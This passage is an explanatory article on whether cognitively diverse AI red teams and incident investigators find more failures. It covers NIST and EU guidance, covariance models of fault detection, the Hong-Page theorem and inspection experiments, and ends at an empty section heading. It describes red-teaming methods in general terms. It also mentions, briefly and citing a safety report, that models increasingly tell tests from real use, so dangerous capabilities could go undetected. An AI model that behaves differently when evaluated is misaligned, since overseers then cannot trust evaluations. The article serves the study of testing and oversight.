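# Cognitive Diversity in AI Red Teams and Incident Investigation

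## What AI red teams and incident investigators do, and what cognitive diversity means

An AI red team deliberately probes an AI system to bring out harmful, insecure or otherwise unwanted behaviour, usually before the public gets to use it. Incident investigators work after a system has caused harm, or nearly has, reconstructing what happened and why to prevent a recurrence. Both jobs depend on somebody thinking of a possibility that the system's builders missed. Official guidance often recommends adding people such as doctors, linguists or fraud examiners to teams of machine-learning engineers, roughly on the grounds that a mixed team will notice more.

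Whether it does see more matters for staffing, because a team has only so many places. Money is one limit and access is another. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for developers of the most capable AI models, provides for evaluators to work on a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and developers who sign the code agree to weigh the security risk of granting such access. So a team of six that takes in two outsiders will usually give up two specialists. The outsiders must then find failures that the absent specialists would have missed, and those failures have to be worth more than whatever the specialists would have found. (A public exercise with hundreds of seats hardly faces this trade-off. A small team testing for bioweapons risk does.)

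### A red team and an investigation, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise patient records for its doctors. The generative AI profile of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a summary with invented details could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment. A red team would first decide which version of the tool to test, which kinds of failure to look for and what would count as success. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists these questions first in its checklist for planning such exercises, along with who is on the team and why.

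The testers then attack the system by writing difficult records, with features such as two patients who share a surname, a drug that one doctor stopped and another restarted, or an abbreviation that means one thing in cardiology and another in obstetrics. They compare each summary with its original, log the errors and rate how serious each one is. The developers use the report to change the system, and the team should then test it again. Feffer and colleagues looked at six exercises on real models and found that some organisations stopped after a single round. The testers in these exercises included handpicked experts, crowds recruited online or at an event, and language models.

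Now suppose the hospital skipped the test, and a patient with a penicillin allergy received penicillin because the summary left the allergy out. An investigator would secure the record, the summary and the logs showing which version of the model produced it, build a timeline, and ask the doctor what was on the screen and how long she had to read it. Speed matters because, as the European Commission chapter warns, by the time a company learns of a serious incident, the relevant information is often scattered and some of it may be gone.

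The investigator tries to list the contributing factors, which are the technical, human and organisational conditions that helped the incident happen. The record may have been too long for the model, so the software cut the oldest pages. The screen may have had no link back to the original, or a manager may have halved the time for checking. Whatever analysis framework they follow, investigators have to decide how far back to trace the causes, and a software engineer might well stop at the cut pages.

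NIST defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI contributes, even indirectly, to harm to health, infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Such harm can build up across thousands of small decisions, as when a system discriminates against a group, so that no single case looks like an accident. Near misses are also worth investigating, because the hospital would have had just as much to learn if a nurse had caught the missing allergy.

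### Two ancestries

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name "red team" to war games in the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. By the 1960s, as Feffer and colleagues note, the US military was using the term "red team" formally. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the method to computer security by having independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems and report the weaknesses they found.

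Military red-teaming changed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Pentagon set up formal red-team units to guard against groupthink, and an army school at Fort Leavenworth began to teach officers how to challenge the assumptions behind a plan. AI red-teaming descends from both military red-teaming and security testing. Security testing calls for hiring skilled intruders, while the later military version calls for people who do not share the planners' assumptions. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI companies have mostly adopted the search for flaws in models and dropped the questioning of assumptions.

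Current definitions of red teaming allow for testing for both security flaws and harmful outputs. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public events, stays close to the security tradition by describing designated teams that use adversarial methods to identify vulnerabilities. The 2023 US executive order on AI (since revoked), as quoted by Feffer and colleagues, used similar language but counted "harmful or discriminatory outputs" among the flaws. That addition affects staffing, because knowing how to break into a system does not teach someone to recognize a discriminatory answer.

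### What kind of difference

Cognitive diversity means differences among team members in knowledge, methods and ways of framing a problem. If mixed teams do find more, it is presumably because one person tries or notices something that the others would not. Cognitive diversity is hard to judge from a CV, so employers and researchers tend to rely on things they can count.

Disciplinary diversity, meaning differences in professional or academic training, is the usual proxy for cognitive diversity. Demographic diversity covers traits such as gender, ethnicity, age, language and nationality. Lived experience is knowledge gained by being in a situation or group rather than by studying it. For example, someone who has injected insulin for twenty years knows how a frightened person words a question about a missed dose, which an endocrinologist's training may not cover. A chatbot will have to answer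 questions worded that way.

Demographic and cognitive diversity often don't match. Two security engineers, one from Brazil and one from Poland, may start with the same ten attacks because they took the same courses and practise in the same hacking competitions. Two women of the same age, from the same town and with the same computer science degree, may attack a chatbot in different ways. One might search for odd strings of characters that get past its filters, while the other pretends to be a worried parent and lets the conversation drift for an hour. Someone who looked only at nationality, gender and degree would rate the first pair as more diverse, but a red team would learn more from the second.

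Stand-ins for cognitive diversity, such as demographic traits, can still be useful. A native speaker of Yoruba can test a model in Yoruba, which a team that speaks only English cannot do, and here the demographic trait is itself the relevant knowledge. Majumdar and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that most testing is still in English and that most red teamers employed by companies have little proficiency in linguistic, sociocultural, historical, legal or ethical matters. But the link between a trait and how people think has to be shown case by case. A manager can't learn much about the value of hiring a lawyer from a study of red-teamers' gender, or about the value of including patients from a study of lawyers.

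An organisation can also try to produce different thinking by assigning people to disagree, without hiring different people. After the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit whose members, whatever their training, had the job of arguing against the prevailing view. Majumdar and colleagues caution that the popular story of a "tenth man" who must disagree with the other nine is partly fiction.

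A mixed team risks losing specialist depth, meaning long training and practice in the field most relevant to the failure it is looking for or trying to explain. A large team can have both depth and diversity, but a small team has few places and must trade one against the other.

### Four tasks

Dealing with a failure takes four kinds of work, and a person can be very good at one and useless at another.

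Elicitation is getting the system to produce the failure. Researchers often score it by attack success rate, the share of red-team attempts that judges count as producing the targeted failure. A team can score very high by finding the same flaw repeatedly. Feffer and colleagues describe an exercise in which testers on a time limit kept returning to one risk area because harmful outputs were easy to produce there. Coverage, the share of a system's existing failures (or kinds of failure) that a team finds, is closer to what a hospital needs to know, but it is much harder to measure because nobody has a full list of those failures.

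Recognition is judging that an output or event is a failure, and how serious it is. An engineer may get the model to write a tenfold overdose into a summary but miss the error because the sentence is fluent and correctly formatted. A pharmacist would notice it at once. NIST suggests splitting the work along these lines when experts are scarce, with members of the public writing prompts and specialists modifying or checking them. If that works, outsiders and specialists can do different tasks instead of competing for the same one, though both still have to be paid for.

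Explanation means working out why the failure happened, which is most of an investigator's job and a smaller part of a red team's. Majumdar and colleagues assign a piece of it to each profession: technical staff look into the model's weaknesses, policy experts into conflicts with regulation, ethicists into clashes of values, and domain specialists into effects in the real world. This division of labour is a sensible enough proposal, but they do not compare a team built that way with a team of engineers who have read about the other fields.

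Action means getting somebody with authority to fix the problem. Majumdar and colleagues warn that red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless somebody tracks the findings, ranks them and checks the repairs. Diversity could well hurt at this stage. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue that AI testing mostly takes a computing perspective and should draw on measurement science and the social and behavioural sciences, but they also describe a communication divide between computing and the other disciplines. An anthropologist may find a failure but report it in a form the engineers cannot use, so it does not get fixed.

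A result about one of these tasks does not carry over to the others. For example, even if laypeople rarely break a model's safeguards, they might still spot a harmful answer that an engineer approved.

### What official guidance assumes

Government bodies already recommend diverse teams in their advice. NIST's main text is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. One part of it, NIST's *Audience* (2023), describes "demographically and disciplinarily diverse teams" as the ideal. Another, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), lists recommended outcomes. Under Govern 3.1, a diverse team should inform decisions about AI risk at every stage, with "diversity of demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise, and backgrounds" given as examples. Under Map 1.2, the people who establish a system's context should "reflect demographic diversity and broad domain and user experience expertise".

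NIST's stated reason is that diverse teams share ideas and assumptions about a technology more openly, which creates chances to identify problems. This claim is about how team members talk to each other, so it applies more to recognizing and explaining problems than to the skill of breaking a model. NIST cites no study for it in either place.

In the companion playbook, NIST's *Govern* lists nine references under Govern 3.1, including an article on diversity in work groups, a study of top management teams and innovation, a *Harvard Business Review* piece urging firms to hire diverse teams to build less biased AI, and a field experiment by Bo Cowgill and colleagues on whether bias comes from programmers or from data. None of the nine titles mentions red-teaming or incident investigation. NIST also cautions on the same page that, without commitment from senior leaders, an organisation's unstated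 incentives can override the benefits of diverse teams, a point that enthusiasts for such teams tend to leave out.

The 2024 generative AI profile is the NIST text that addresses red teams directly. NIST writes that organisations can use red teams with a mix of demographic backgrounds and disciplines to find flaws in the different settings where people will use a system. The sentence has no citation, and it claims little, because almost any team can find flaws. A manager choosing six people needs to know whether a diverse team would find more flaws, or more serious ones, than six specialists would. In the same paragraph, NIST also asks for domain expertise and awareness of the social and cultural setting, but it does not suggest what to do when the budget cannot cover all three.

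The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation, and climate change from its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), according to the notice that now heads the document. As of August 2026 the revision was still in progress. The heading of Govern 3, which begins with "Workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility", is an obvious candidate for deletion. It is unclear whether the framework's advice on mixing disciplines would go with it. NIST cited no test of team performance when it wrote that advice or in its notice of the change.

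The EU's code takes a narrower line. Developers who sign it promise that their model evaluation teams will "combine technical expertise with relevant domain knowledge of the systemic risk", so as to reach a "multi-disciplinary understanding". The suggested qualifications in the European Commission chapter are those of specialists: a doctorate or equivalent research record relevant to the risk, a published or widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in a directly relevant field. The passage contains nothing on demographic traits or lived experience, and no evidence for the mix that it recommends. In practice it describes a machine-learning expert sitting next to, say, a virologist. That is disciplinary diversity of a sort, but each member is there for depth. (Elsewhere in the chapter the drafters do recognise the importance of engaging "expert or lay representatives of civil society"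 in understanding a model's effects.)

The code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter may point to the norms that will shape expectations worldwide. The AI Act is the law behind the code, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce its rules for providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

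The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes its writers as "a diverse team with over 30 members", with reviewers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. That description covers the authorship of a research survey and is hardly advice on who should attack a model. The report also observes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. This is more relevant to staffing, because if it is true, elicitation is getting harder, which on its face favours specialists.

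Investigators get much less attention than red teams. Govern 3.1 covers managing AI risk throughout a system's life, so it presumably applies after an accident too. But the discussion of incidents in NIST's generative AI profile covers logging, reporting and information sharing, and gives no advice on who should investigate.

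## Formal models of when a mixed team finds more failures

The official advice gives no rule for deciding when a team should choose an outsider over a specialist. Software engineers have had something close to such a rule since the 1980s, because they face much the same choice whenever they split a testing budget between methods.

Engineers had hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program, so that one version would keep working when another failed. In experiments, the versions tended to fail together. Eckhardt and Lee proposed in 1985 that this happens because some inputs are harder than others. For example, landing in wind shear is harder for a flight-control program than flying level in calm air. If one version fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model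 to teams that use different methods and so find different inputs hard.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues applied the same mathematics to people looking for faults in a single program, a situation close to a red team's (*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, 2000).

### What both searchers miss

Searcher A misses a given failure in a system with probability a, and searcher B misses it with probability b. Both probabilities vary from failure to failure. Under the model's assumption that A and B miss any given failure independently, they both miss it with probability a × b. A team of two misses a failure only when both members do, so the share of failures it is expected to miss is the average of a × b over all the failures.

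To work that out, write each miss rate as its average plus a deviation, so that a = A + d and b = B + e. Multiplying gives AB + Ae + Bd + de. When we average over all failures, the two middle terms vanish, because deviations from an average cancel out. That leaves:

average chance that both miss = A × B + average of (d × e)

The last term is the covariance of the two miss rates. It is positive when the failures that are hard for A are also hard for B, and the pair then does worse than expected from their separate scores. It is negative when A tends to catch what B misses, and the pair then does better than expected.

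If two searchers have identical miss rates, d and e are equal, so the covariance is an average of squares and can't be negative. A second searcher of the same kind therefore adds less than a naive calculation predicts, unless every failure is equally hard to find.

Suppose half of a chatbot's failures are of type X, say security holes, and half are of type Y, say bad medical advice. A specialist finds an X failure with chance 0.8 and a Y failure with chance 0.1. Two such specialists both miss an X failure with chance 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and a Y failure with chance 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The average is 0.425, so they find 57.5% of the failures. (Multiplying their average miss rates and ignoring the covariance would have given 69.75%.)

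An outsider who finds X with chance 0.1 and Y with chance 0.5 finds 30% of the failures on her own, against 45% for a specialist. If she replaces one specialist, the new pair misses X with chance 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and Y with chance 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. These average 0.315, so the pair finds 68.5% of the failures. The formula gives the same result. The product of the average miss rates is 0.55 × 0.7 = 0.385, and adding the covariance of −0.07 gives 0.315.

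### When one kind of failure does most of the harm

A simple count of failures gives a rude answer the same weight as one that leads to a death. Littlewood and colleagues also weight each fault by how often it makes the program fail in use. Their formula still holds with those weights, and it also holds if faults are weighted by harm instead.

If X failures carry 90% of the harm, the two specialists catch 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.19, or 88.3% of it. The mixed pair catches 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.55, or 79.3%. The covariance is still negative under these weights, at about −0.025, so complementary blind spots alone don't justify including the outsider. The two pairs tie when X failures carry 72% of the harm. Littlewood and colleagues report a similar case, projected from an experiment on railway-signalling code, in which two searchers of the same kind narrowly beat a mixed pair despite negative covariance.

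Team size matters too. The table gives the same calculation for teams of two and of six.

| Team | X failures found | Y failures found | All failures found | Harm caught if X carries 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 96% | 19% | 57.5% | 88.3% |
| One specialist, one outsider | 82% | 55% | 68.5% | 79.3% |
| Six specialists | 99.99% | 46.9% | 73.4% | 94.7% |
| Four specialists, two outsiders | 99.9% | 83.6% | 91.7% | 98.2% |

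With six places, the mixed team does better even when measured by harm. Four specialists already find nearly every X failure, so a fifth and a sixth would find almost no additional ones.

That depends on X failures being easy for specialists. Suppose instead that a specialist finds an X failure only one time in ten and an outsider never does. Six specialists then catch 46.9% of the harm, and four specialists with two outsiders catch 39.3%. So the case for staying specialised is strongest when even experts rarely find the worst failures. A team lead can count duplicate reports to see whether several experts keep finding the same failures. If they do, they have probably found most of what they will find, which is a good reason to bring in somebody else.

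Littlewood and colleagues also prove that if two As together do as well as two Bs, then one of each does better than either pair, provided that A and B differ at all. Because the average of (a − b)² is positive, the average of a² plus the average of b² is more than twice the average of a × b. If the averages of a² and b² are equal, each must therefore be larger than the average of a × b. The result holds even if the covariance isn't negative.

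The result assumes that the pairs are equally good, but in the example above two outsiders would find only 47% of the failures, while the specialists would find 57.5%. Littlewood and colleagues suggest closing such a gap by giving the weaker method more time. A red-team lead could do that by hiring the outsider for more days, if her daily rate is low enough.

To use any of this, somebody has to estimate the miss rates without a full list of the system's failures. Littlewood and colleagues propose estimating rates for broad classes of fault and then reweighting them for each new program. X and Y in the example are classes of this kind. Treating all the failures in a class as equally hard makes a team of two similar people look better than it is, because it ignores the variation within the class. The 57.5% for the two specialists is therefore probably too high. (The mixed pair's figure could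 be off in either direction.)

### The "diversity trumps ability" theorem

The models so far assume that testers search alone and pool their results, but testers also build on each other's work. Suppose an engineer can get a chatbot to recommend an overdose in 80% of sessions but notices the error only 25% of the time, while a pharmacist gets such a recommendation in 25% of sessions and notices the error 80% of the time. Each finds the failure in 20% of sessions. If they work separately and their misses are independent, at least one of them finds it 36% of the time. If the pharmacist reads the engineer's transcripts, they find it at least 64% of the time.

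The social scientist Scott Page, in *Making the Difference*, calls this kind of gain superadditivity and argues that the benefit of diversity in problem solving comes from it. He and the economist Lu Hong had earlier published a strong mathematical version of the idea in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), claiming that a team picked at random can beat a team of the best individual performers.

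Their theorem is about a finite set of possible solutions to a problem, each with a value. A "problem solver" is a fixed rule that takes one solution as a starting point and returns the same solution or another. A solver's ability is the average value it reaches over all the starting points. The original paper left some of the assumptions unstated. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, lists eleven, which in plain words are:

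1. All solvers agree on the value of every solution.
2. Exactly one solution is the best.
3. No two solutions have the same value.
4. No solver ever makes a solution worse.
5. A solver gains nothing by trying again from where it stopped.
6. Every solver fails to reach the best solution from at least one starting point.
7. For every solution short of the best, at least one solver will move to a different one.
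8. One solver has a higher average score than all the others.
9. A group works as a relay, with each member starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can move.
10. There are unlimited identical copies of every solver.
11. The organiser draws one group at random, with every kind of solver having some chance of selection. The rival group consists of the top performers in a separate random pool, and may contain many copies of one solver. The groups and the pool can be as large as necessary.

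Under these conditions, with probability one, there is a group size and a pool size at which the random group outperforms an equally large group of the pool's best members.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, explains the proof with a die. Each face stands for one of six solvers, and number 1 is the best. If the die is thrown fifty times, the group of fifty almost certainly contains all six solvers. If it is thrown 10,000 times, number 1 comes up far more than fifty times, so the best fifty in that pool are all copies of number 1.

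The group with all six solvers always reaches the best solution because, until it does, some solver can improve on the current one, and there are only finitely many solutions. The fifty copies do no better than a single copy, since trying again adds nothing, and a single copy sometimes gets stuck, so the random group does better. As the numbers of throws grow without limit, "almost certainly" becomes "with probability one".

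Romaniega gives a small example of the relay. Four solutions, a to d, are worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. The best solver can move only from a to b and from c to d, and another solver can move only from b to c. Starting from a, a team made up only of copies of the best solver would get stuck at b, however many copies it had. If the team includes the other solver, that solver moves from b to c, and the best solver then moves from c to d.

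### What the critics found

Thompson showed that Hong and Page's theorem was false as published because it omitted the assumption that no two solutions have the same value. In her counterexample, the four solutions are worth 1, 2, 2 and 3. The solvers pass the work back and forth between the two solutions worth 2, and the group does no better than its best member.

That is easy to repair, but Thompson's larger complaint is that the repaired theorem is trivial. The premises already guarantee that the whole set of solvers always succeeds and that the best one sometimes fails. The probability theory only ensures that the random group is large enough to include every solver and that the rival group contains only copies of one solver.

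For anyone staffing a red team, the theorem's most serious flaw is its assumption that copies add nothing. Thompson remarks that ten copies of one algorithm set to painting a house would paint the same wall ten times, but ten people are unlikely to do that. In the covariance example, a second specialist raised the share of X failures found from 80% to 96%. In Hong and Page's setting, the second specialist would have added nothing, so the theorem's comparison excludes any benefit from depth.

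Hong and Page presented their result as an answer to the practical question of whether an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants should hire the twenty with the best scores or twenty at random. Romaniega objects that the theorem doesn't address this, because the top twenty would be twenty different people. The theorem in effect compares one imperfect person with a group large enough to include everyone the task requires.

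Both critics also emphasize that the random group normally contains the best solver, but this objection is weaker. In Romaniega's four-solution example, two weaker solvers can beat the best one if they get stuck in different places, although he says that no group can beat the best solver without including it. His third solver can only move from a to b, but together with the one that moves from b to c, it reaches an average of 13/16 over the four starting points, compared with 3/4 for the best solver.

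Romaniega then proves a theorem with the opposite conclusion. In his model, members can disagree, and the group stops if one person undoes another's step. No member of his "ability" group ever makes a solution worse. His "diversity" group has a wider range of moves, but one member makes one solution worse. The ability group always reaches the best solution, while the diversity group sometimes gets stuck. He doesn't think this theorem has any social content either, and offers it to show how much the conclusion depends on the assumptions.

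Still, the contrast helps separate the tasks of a red team. A tester who submits a worthless attack wastes some time but doesn't erase anyone else's finding, whereas an investigator who talks colleagues out of a correct explanation does real damage. Romaniega's version better describes a committee that has to agree on one account of an incident, where a weak member does more harm.

Page's reply appeared at the end of a hostile article, The College Fix's *Mathematicians refute oft-cited ‘diversity trumps ability’ study*. He agreed that the conditions were strong, as they had to be for the random group to win every time. He wrote that the extreme result was meant to test whether a random group could beat the best at all, and that the conditions under which it always wins are probably a small subset of those under which it usually wins. He dismissed the missing assumption as a technicality,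 because exact ties have zero probability when values are random. He also accepted that conditions can be constructed in which ability wins, and said that a group's potential depends on both ability and diversity.

This claim is much more modest than the one in his 2007 book *The Difference*, where he wrote that "diversity trumps ability" was as true as 1 + 1 = 2. The answer about ties is fair for random numbers but less so for real problems, where people often can't tell which of two options is better, as Romaniega notes. The critics are right about the theorem itself, and a manager can't infer from it that six varied testers will beat six experts.

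Hong and Page's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the value of every solution and recognizes the best one on reaching it. This assumption matters particularly for AI, and it fails for the engineer who misses an overdose because the sentence reads well. The theorem therefore doesn't cover differences in how well people recognize failures, although recognition may be where a doctor or a lawyer adds most to a team of engineers.

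### Simulations in which expertise wins

Page's defence relies mainly on the computer simulation that Hong and Page published with the theorem. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated it with slightly different settings in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*. They placed 2,000 points in a ring and gave each a random value from 1 to 100. Each searcher had three step lengths between 1 and 12. A searcher with steps of 4, 12 and 5 checked the point 4 places ahead, moved there if its value was higher, then did the same with 12 and 5. It repeated this cycle until none of the three steps led to a higher value.

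Grim and colleagues scored all 1,320 such searchers, then compared the best nine with nine chosen at random, each group working as a relay. Over 1,000 runs, the random groups reached an average value of 94.82 and the best performers 92.53. The random group did better in 97.6% of runs, so the result is reliable in this setting.

Thompson had also reproduced it, using ten searchers and steps of up to 20. She then assembled groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, and these did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists have long used in algorithms. But the measure compares step lengths position by position, so it counts a searcher with steps 1, 2, 3 as completely different from one with steps 3, 1, 2, although both have the same three moves. Her result may therefore reflect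 how the measure works more than the effect of diversity.

Grim and colleagues object to calling the best performers experts, because an expert should do well on more than one problem of the same kind. On one random ring, all nine of the top searchers had both 4 and 12 among their steps, but on the next two rings, none of the top nine had either number. Success on one ring barely predicted success on another, so the best performers were more like the luckiest searchers than experts.

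They then smoothed the rings so that neighbouring points had similar values. High performers on one ring now tended to do well on others, which looks more like real expertise, and groups of the best performers beat random groups. When the searchers could draw on a wider range of step lengths, random groups did better again. When members searched simultaneously instead of in relay, mixed groups of experts and non-experts did particularly well.

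For a red team, the comparable question is whether skill carries over from one system to the next. If the people who broke last year's chatbot can usually break this year's, their record is a good reason to hire them. If each new model fails differently, past success is weaker evidence, and choosing people with different approaches makes more sense. Companies with several years of test logs could check whether skill carries over.

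These simulations are a poor basis for exact thresholds. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated and analysed two of Hong and Page's models, including the one-dimensional kind, and judged both inadequate for studying the trade-off between diversity and ability. They conclude that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

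*Ability and Diversity of Skills*, by Geller and Misiurewicz, presents a simpler model without copies. There are, for example, twenty possible skills, and some of them work on each problem. A team makes progress if any member succeeds with any of those skills. In one case, two people have two skills each, and each skill succeeds half the time when it is relevant. On the hardest problems, where only one skill works, the team succeeds 7.5% of the time if the two people share the same skills and 10% if they have no skill in common.

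Raising either member's ability also helps, on problems of every difficulty. In one of Geller and Misiurewicz's comparisons, a weaker team with no overlap in skills did better on hard problems than a stronger team with identical skills, but worse on easy ones. "Hard" has a different meaning here than in the earlier result that specialists should stay together when the worst failures are hard to find, so the two results don't conflict. In Geller and Misiurewicz's model, a hard problem is one that few skills can solve, and nobody knows beforehand which skills those are. In the covariance example, the team knew that the outsider couldn't find X failures.

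Geller and Misiurewicz also apply their model to defenders who must block every line of an attack. Suppose two defenders each cover ten of twenty possible lines and stop 70% of attacks on each line they cover. If an attack uses two lines, they block both 49% of the time when they cover different lines, and about 20% of the time when they cover the same ones. A red team that only has to show that a model can be broken is like the attacker and needs a single success, but one that has to tell a hospital that its software is safe is closer to the defender. Any kind of failure it overlooks can still hurt someone, so gaps in its coverage matter more.

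### Averaging severity ratings

Red teams also have to estimate things, such as how serious a failure is. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, a simulation study, summarises earlier research as finding that diversity matters more than individual ability for estimating quantities, and that individual ability tends to matter more for hard technical problems.

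Page has popularised an identity, which he and Hong call the diversity prediction theorem, that helps to explain the first half of that pattern. Several people estimate a number, and the group's answer is the average of their estimates. Then:

squared error of the group's answer = average squared error of the individuals − average squared distance of their estimates from the group's answer

The last term, the "diversity" of the estimates, is their variance. The identity follows from writing each person's error as the difference between their estimate and the group's answer, plus the group's own error, then squaring and averaging. The cross term drops out because differences from an average add up to zero.

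Suppose the true severity of a failure is 7 out of 10. An engineer rates it 4 and a nurse rates it 8. Their squared errors are 9 and 1, which average 5. Each rating is 2 away from the group's average of 6, so the diversity is 4. The group's squared error is 5 − 4 = 1. Two engineers who both rate it 5 have a lower average squared error of 4 but no diversity, so their group's squared error is also 4. The mixed pair gives the better rating even though its members are less accurate on average.

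More diversity is not always better. If the ratings are 1 and 7, the diversity rises to 9, but the average squared error rises to 18 and the group's error is 9. Romaniega stresses that the two terms can't vary independently, because both depend on the same estimates. He points out that Page said in a lecture that a large group error requires low diversity, which this example contradicts. Elsewhere, though, Page warns against choosing the group with the most diversity, since such a group must also have a high average error.

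The identity guarantees that the average does at least as well as the typical member, but not that it does as well as the best one. Suppose the correct rating for a tenfold overdose is 10, and a pharmacist gives it a 10 while four engineers give it a 2. The average is 3.6. The team would have done better to ask only the pharmacist, if it had known whom to ask.

The identity also doesn't apply to searching for failures, because it requires a number to estimate, a true value and a group that takes the mean. A search succeeds if any member of the team succeeds. If one tester out of five finds a way to extract patient records, the team has found it, even though the other four failed. This is why the covariance model multiplies together the testers' chances of missing a failure.

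In an incident investigation, judging how much each contributing factor mattered is a form of estimation, so averaging the members' judgments could help, although there is rarely a true value to check against. Listing the possible factors is a search, so only one member needs to think of a given factor, such as a manager's decision to halve the time for checking. A panel that put every suggestion to a majority vote would lose this advantage, because a factor that only one member had noticed would probably get one vote.

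## Experiments on teams and fault-finders outside AI

The covariance model requires miss rates, which software researchers have measured for decades by giving many people the same document or screen and asking each to list its faults. Most of these experiments test recognition much more than elicitation because the faults are already in the material, whereas a chatbot's worst answer may appear only once in two hundred conversations.

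### Inspectors without computing degrees

A requirements document describes in ordinary language what a program should do, and inspectors read it for defects such as missing cases or contradictory clauses. Carver, Nagappan and Page (2008), in *The Impact of Educational Background on the Effectiveness of Requirements Inspections*, ran a controlled inspection with over 70 professionals at Microsoft. Those with degrees in subjects unrelated to computer science found significantly more defects than the computer science graduates. Neither a master's degree or doctorate nor earlier industry experience made a significant difference. The only kind of experience that helped was writing requirements.

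Albayrak and Carver (2014), in *Investigation of individual factors impacting the effectiveness of requirements inspections*, repeated the experiment with 69 professional developers at three companies in Turkey. Again, people with degrees related to software engineering did worse than those with other degrees. Experience did matter this time, as did the inspector's company and command of English. Carver worked on both studies, so the replication isn't fully independent, but few claims about outsiders have been replicated at all.

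This result has at least two possible explanations. Computer scientists may fill gaps in a document from their own knowledge, so they understand what the writer meant without noticing that the words are missing. Or the difference may come from hiring, since nobody assigned the degrees at random. A history graduate who gets a technical job at Microsoft has probably had to be better at something than a computer science graduate in a similar job. If that something is careful reading, the degree itself had no effect.

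The main result in both experiments is also about individuals. A manager who followed it literally would hire six people without computing degrees, and that team would be no more diverse than a team of six people with them. A mixed team would do best only if the two groups tended to find different defects.

### Novices, specialists and double specialists

*Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation* (Nielsen, 1992) gives enough detail to check for that. In a heuristic evaluation, people compare a design with a short list of principles, such as "prevent errors", and note where it falls short. Nielsen's evaluators read a printed dialogue in which a customer tries to move $1,000 between two accounts by pressing telephone keys. The customer hears "You do not have access to use this function" only after entering and confirming everything.

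Sixty-four people evaluated this dialogue. The novices were computer science students who had finished one programming course and had no formal knowledge of interface design. The usability specialists had graduate degrees, several years of experience, or both. The "double specialists" knew both usability and this kind of telephone system. They and Nielsen identified sixteen problems in all, eight of which he classed as major.

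| | 31 novices | 19 usability specialists | 14 double specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major problems found, average per person | 29% | 46% | 61% |
| Minor problems found, average per person | 15% | 36% | 59% |
| All problems found, average per person | 22% | 41% | 60% |
| Team size needed to find about three-quarters or more | 14 | 3 | 2 |

Five problems accounted for much of the double specialists' lead over ordinary specialists. In one, callers heard "Enter one for account information" and had to remember the number before they knew whether they wanted that option. Of the double specialists, 71% objected to this order, compared with 11% of the ordinary specialists. On a screen, the same order does no harm and is probably better. The two groups did about equally well on several other problems. Nielsen concludes that the double specialists weren't necessarily better at usability in general,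 but found more problems because they had experience with telephone systems.

He also lists the share of each group that found each problem, which is all the covariance calculation requires. Two double specialists picked at random would be expected to find about 80% of the sixteen problems. Replacing one of them with an ordinary specialist lowers the expected share to about 74%, and replacing one with a novice lowers it to about 66%. One double specialist working alone finds 60%, so the novice adds very little. This is because double specialists were more likely than novices to find each of the sixteen problems.

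In a team of six, replacing one double specialist with an ordinary specialist would make little difference. Six double specialists would find about 97% of the problems, and the replacement would lower that share by less than half a percentage point.

More than half of the novices found each of the three problems that Nielsen considered catastrophic, including the late error message. At those rates, five students working separately would have at least a 98% chance of finding any given one of the three. This is encouraging for cheap public testing of blatant failures. However, Nielsen alone judged the severity of this system's problems, and no customers tried the system to confirm his ranking.

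The experiment is better evidence about beginners than about outsiders. A first-year student lacks the specialist's knowledge and has no different knowledge to offer instead. A bank clerk who spends her days on the phone with confused customers, or a blind man who does all his banking by phone, might have found a problem that was not among the sixteen. Nielsen himself left six of the sixteen off his first list and added them after reading what other people had written.

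At first sight Nielsen's specialists and Carver's non-computer-scientists point in opposite directions. But in both cases the knowledge that helped was knowledge of the thing under inspection, whether telephone menus or requirements. A computer science degree isn't specialist depth for every task in a software company, and a machine-learning engineer isn't automatically the specialist when the failure is a wrong drug dose in a patient summary. For a team with few places, the double specialists suggest another option, which is to look for one person with both kinds of training. A doctor who has spent two years attacking language models takes up a single place. (There aren't many of them, and Nielsen notes that even ordinary usability experts can be hard to find and expensive.)

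### How much similar experts already differ

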